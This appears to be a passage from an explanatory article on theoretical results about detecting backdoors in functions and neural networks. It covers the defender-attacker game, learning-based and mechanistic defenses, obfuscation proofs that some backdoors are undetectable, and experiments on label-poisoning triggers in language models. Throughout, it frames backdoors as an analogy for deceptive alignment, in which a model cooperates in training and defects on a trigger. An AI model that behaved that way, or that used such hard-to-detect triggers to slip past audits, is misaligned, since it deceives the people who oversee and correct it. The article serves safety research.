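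4. The referee tosses a coin and gives the defender either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger. The defender has to decide which it is.

The defender sees the full description of the function, including any weights, and how it labels other random inputs, but never sees the other function. A class is $\varepsilon$-defendable with confidence $1-\delta$ if some method wins with probability at least $1-\delta$ against every attacker, compared with one half for guessing.

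### Why the trigger is random

Without some restriction on the attacker, it would be impossible to tell an original function from a backdoored one. Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with functions that each return 1 on a single input and 0 on all others.

If the attacker could see the trigger before choosing the original function, it could choose a lock that opens on the trigger as the original and a lock that opens on another random input as the backdoored function. Whether given the original or the backdoored function, the defender would see a lock and an unrelated input that does not open it. No method of telling the two cases apart could beat guessing, even though the functions differ on only two inputs.

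In the actual game, the attacker must choose the original lock before seeing the trigger. If inputs are uniformly random, the original lock almost certainly doesn't open on the trigger, so the backdoored lock must open on it to behave differently. The defender can therefore try the input and report a backdoor if the lock opens.

### Defense with unlimited computing time

If computing time is unlimited, the result depends almost entirely on the VC dimension of the class, which is the largest number of inputs that its functions can label in every possible way. For example, rules that label a number 1 if it exceeds some cutoff and 0 otherwise have a VC dimension of 1, because they can give any single number either label, but no cutoff labels 3 as 1 and 5 as 0. The VC dimension of neural networks is similar to their number of parameters, according to *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*,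 the Alignment Research Center's explanation of its paper.

Christiano and colleagues prove that for a class of VC dimension $d$, the best possible confidence is

$$\max\left(\tfrac12,\; 1-\Theta(d\varepsilon)\right),$$

where $\Theta(d\varepsilon)$ means $d\varepsilon$ up to a constant factor. The defender therefore wins almost every time if the backdoor changes far fewer than one input in $d$.

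If the attacker may change one input in $d$, they can take $d$ inputs that the class can label in every possible way, label them by tossing coins, and then flip the label of the trigger. The new labels look as random as the old ones, so the defender learns nothing from them.

When $\varepsilon$ is much smaller, the defender can label a random sample with the suspicious function, learn a new function from the sample, and check whether the two functions agree on the given input. If the sample is small enough, it probably contains no altered inputs, so the new function approximates the original. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and takes a majority vote.

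Suppose $d$ is 1,000 and the backdoor changes one input in a million. A sample of 200,000 inputs has at most a one in five chance of including an altered one. If it includes none, the best learning method gets the original label of a new random input wrong at most 0.5% of the time (1,000/200,000). The trigger is also a random input, so the same bound applies to it. With enough votes, the defender wins at least about 98.5% of the time.

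A real flaw would probably have to be this rare to survive training. If a network has about as many training examples as parameters, a flaw affecting much more than one input in $d$ would come up repeatedly during training, so training would tend to remove it.

### Defense in polynomial time

The learning method behind the general theorem takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues call a class efficiently defendable if a polynomial-time method can win with any desired confidence when $\varepsilon$ is below some inverse polynomial. If an efficient algorithm can PAC-learn the class, the defender can use it in the voting method, so every efficiently PAC-learnable class is efficiently defendable.

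A class of rules can be defendable without being efficiently learnable, at least if all programs can look up a shared random function. Such a function can define a class of $2^n$ rules, each labeling every $n$-bit input as if by a separate coin toss. No efficient algorithm can learn these rules from examples. But any two of them disagree on about half of all inputs, so the attacker cannot find a second rule that nearly matches the first, and the defender wins by always answering "original". Christiano and colleagues conjecture that pseudorandom functions (PRFs) would also work, but a proof would have to address the possibility that two keys give nearly the same function.

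Decision trees are a more natural example of a class where defense is easier than learning. A decision tree checks one bit of the input at a time and gives its answer when it reaches a leaf. Suppose the trees have at most 1,000 leaves and the inputs are uniformly random. An input reaches a given leaf $k$ steps down with probability $2^{-k}$, so the chance that it takes more than 20 steps is less than 0.05%. The original tree therefore almost certainly answers the trigger within 20 steps.

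If the backdoored tree also answered the trigger within 20 steps, the two trees would check at most 40 bits between them. They would disagree on every input that matches the trigger on those bits, which is at least one input in $2^{40}$, or about one in a trillion. A backdoor that changes a smaller share of inputs must therefore make the tree take more than 20 steps on the trigger, and the defender can flag any input that takes more than 20.

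This defense takes no longer than running the tree once. Unlike the voting method, which learns a substitute for the function, it examines how the function reaches its answer. Christiano and colleagues call such defenses mechanistic and say few examples exist. They leave open whether Boolean formulas, which Kearns and Valiant showed are hard to learn, can be defended efficiently.

### Why general circuits cannot be defended

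Christiano and colleagues prove that efficient defense is impossible for polynomial-size Boolean circuits if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. An indistinguishability obfuscator is an efficient program that rewrites a circuit without changing what it computes. If two circuits of the same size compute the same function, no feasible test can determine which one a rewritten version came from.

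The original function in the proof is an obfuscated puncturable pseudorandom function. Its key can be turned into a punctured key that computes the function's value on every input except one. To someone who has only the punctured key, the missing value looks like a random bit. The backdoored function is an obfuscated circuit that contains a key punctured at the trigger, together with the wrong value for the trigger.

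The proof compares both functions with a third circuit, which contains the punctured key and the right value:

1. The original and the third circuit compute the same function, so obfuscation makes them indistinguishable.
2. The third circuit and the backdoored one differ only in the stored value. The right value looks like a coin toss, so no feasible test can tell whether the stored one is right or wrong.

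By the hybrid argument, no feasible defender can tell the original function from the backdoored one with more than a negligible advantage, even when given the trigger. A defender with unlimited time would almost always win, because the functions differ on one input in $2^n$ and the VC dimension of the class is only polynomial.

In 2021, Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai showed how to build an indistinguishability obfuscator from well-studied assumptions. But Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa write in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) that backdoor constructions that use such an obfuscator remain far from practical.

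### From the game to a trained model

Christiano and colleagues study backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment, the possibility that an AI system behaves well in training so that it can behave differently later. In the analogy, the training process is the attacker, the original function is a cooperative model, the backdoored function is a deceptive one, and the trigger is an input on which the deceptive model stops cooperating.

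Ordinary training is not designed to defeat a defender. Christiano and colleagues think training is unlikely to produce anything like their obfuscated pseudorandom function. They find it much more plausible that a trained network could be obfuscated in a looser sense, since researchers still struggle to understand how such networks work.

Developers can also observe the whole training process, which the defender in the game cannot. In the circuit proof, a defender who had the original key could compute the right answer for the trigger and see that the backdoored function gets it wrong. Training records might help developers in a similar way, but nobody has proved that they would be enough.

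The results that favor the defender are no easier to apply to trained models. A deceptive model's trigger would depend on the model's reasoning about its situation, so the defender could not treat the trigger as a random input. Learning a replacement model could also fail, because the same kind of training might produce the same deception.

A mechanistic defense might avoid this problem by detecting the computation that a model uses to determine whether it is in training. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is working on such methods. Its executive director's post *Returning to ARC* describes a plan to find mechanistic explanations of network behavior and use them to detect misalignment. ARC's *Competing with sampling* predicts that these methods will do much better on trained networks than worst-case bounds suggest, but this is unproven.

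### Have contrived flaws foreshadowed real ones?

Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the models in their proofs behave in contrived ways. They reply that cryptographic flaws that first seemed artificial have repeatedly foreshadowed real attacks. Their example is a weakness in smart contracts, programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency. People regarded it as a theoretical edge case until 2016, when an attacker used it to steal more than $60 million.

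This is a good reason to take such theorems seriously when someone may be trying to exploit a system. It is weaker evidence about ordinary training, where nobody is trying to plant a flaw. We also can't tell from a single example how many contrived flaws never led to a real attack.

The Fiat–Shamir transformation, a standard way to turn an interactive proof into one that anyone can check later, shows that a flaw can remain confined to contrived cases for decades. Schneier on Security's *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol* says that dozens of papers since 1986 have described unusual cases in which the transformation is insecure. The post discusses an attack by Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov that extends the problem to slightly less strange but "still highly contrived" situations, and Schneier expects no practical attacks to follow. Cryptography Engineering's *How to prove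 false statements?* calls the same attack real, "albeit wildly contrived".

Even a contrived counterexample rules out a universal guarantee. If indistinguishability obfuscation and one-way functions exist, no efficient auditor is guaranteed to catch every backdoor in every model. The theorems are therefore most relevant to people who use models from trainers they do not trust.

Goldwasser and colleagues' constructions for defenders who can see all the weights cover only networks with one hidden layer. For one of these constructions, Bogdanov and colleagues report that someone without the secret key can manipulate the model more effectively than the person who planted the backdoor. *Cryptography and AI*, a set of slides by Vaikuntanathan, who co-wrote the 2022 paper, lists as an open question whether classifiers can have undetectable backdoors when the defender sees everything. The slides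 also describe methods that remove some backdoors without detecting them.

### Gradient descent is not a cryptographer

Critics of these theorems reply that gradient descent will not produce an obfuscated pseudorandom function by accident. Bogdanov and colleagues support this claim by pointing out that cryptographic systems depend on exact arithmetic in rigid structures, and that small changes can destroy their security. They add that neural networks cannot easily express such operations or learn them from noisy data.

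Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves a version of this reply for backdoors that enter a model only through the labels of its training data. Suppose an attacker has a secret rule for which inputs are triggers, and trains a model on labeled examples until it reacts correctly to new inputs. The training procedure has then learned the rule, because the model's reactions predict which inputs are triggers. Efficient training therefore can't use labels alone to install a rule that no efficient algorithm can learn. If training can install the rule, a defender with as many labeled examples can run the same procedure and predict the triggers equally well.

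Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023 as inputs. In the easy case, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. In the hard case, a list was a trigger if the sum of all 16 numbers, each multiplied by a secret weight, was at least 512 after reduction modulo 1,024. The table gives accuracy on new inputs after training with 10,000 triggers, where guessing would score 50%.

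| Secret rule | Attacker's models | Defender's models |
|---|---|---|
| One position | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| Weighted sum of all positions | 50–51% | 48–51% |

With the hard rule, the attacker's models still scored 82–87% on their own training examples, so they had memorized many labels without learning the rule. Lists of 16 numbers are too short for cryptographic security, but even at that length the rule was too hard for the models to learn with this kind of training.

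The proof assumes the defender has labeled examples of the trigger, which may be hard to get if triggers are rare. It does not apply to an attacker who changes the weights directly. It also does not cover a trigger that arises as a side effect of training, because nobody has used the trigger's rule to label examples.

A theorem by Bogdanov and colleagues shows that hardness can occur in a network without anyone designing it in. They study networks whose first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, a common way to reduce the size of data. A layer that turns 1,000 bits into ten numbers has $2^{1000}$ possible inputs, so some pairs of inputs must give outputs that agree to more than 20 decimal places. Under standard assumptions about lattice problems, no efficient algorithm can find pairs with such close outputs when the layer is large enough.

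The theorem applies to every network of the kind it covers, including honestly trained ones, so it is more than an existence theorem. But the hardness comes from a random first layer that training leaves unchanged, whereas language models normally train their first layer too. The theorem also restricts the later layers. In an honestly trained network, close pairs that nobody can find are also unlikely to cause much harm.

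*Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026) claims that training models to justify their behavior may push them toward triggers as hard to predict as a pseudorandom function. But the trigger in its experiment was a question about body weight, which anyone can recognize by its topic, so the experiment did not test the theorem's premise. Testing it would require a trigger that a trained model applies consistently to new inputs but that other models cannot learn to predict, even from many labeled examples.
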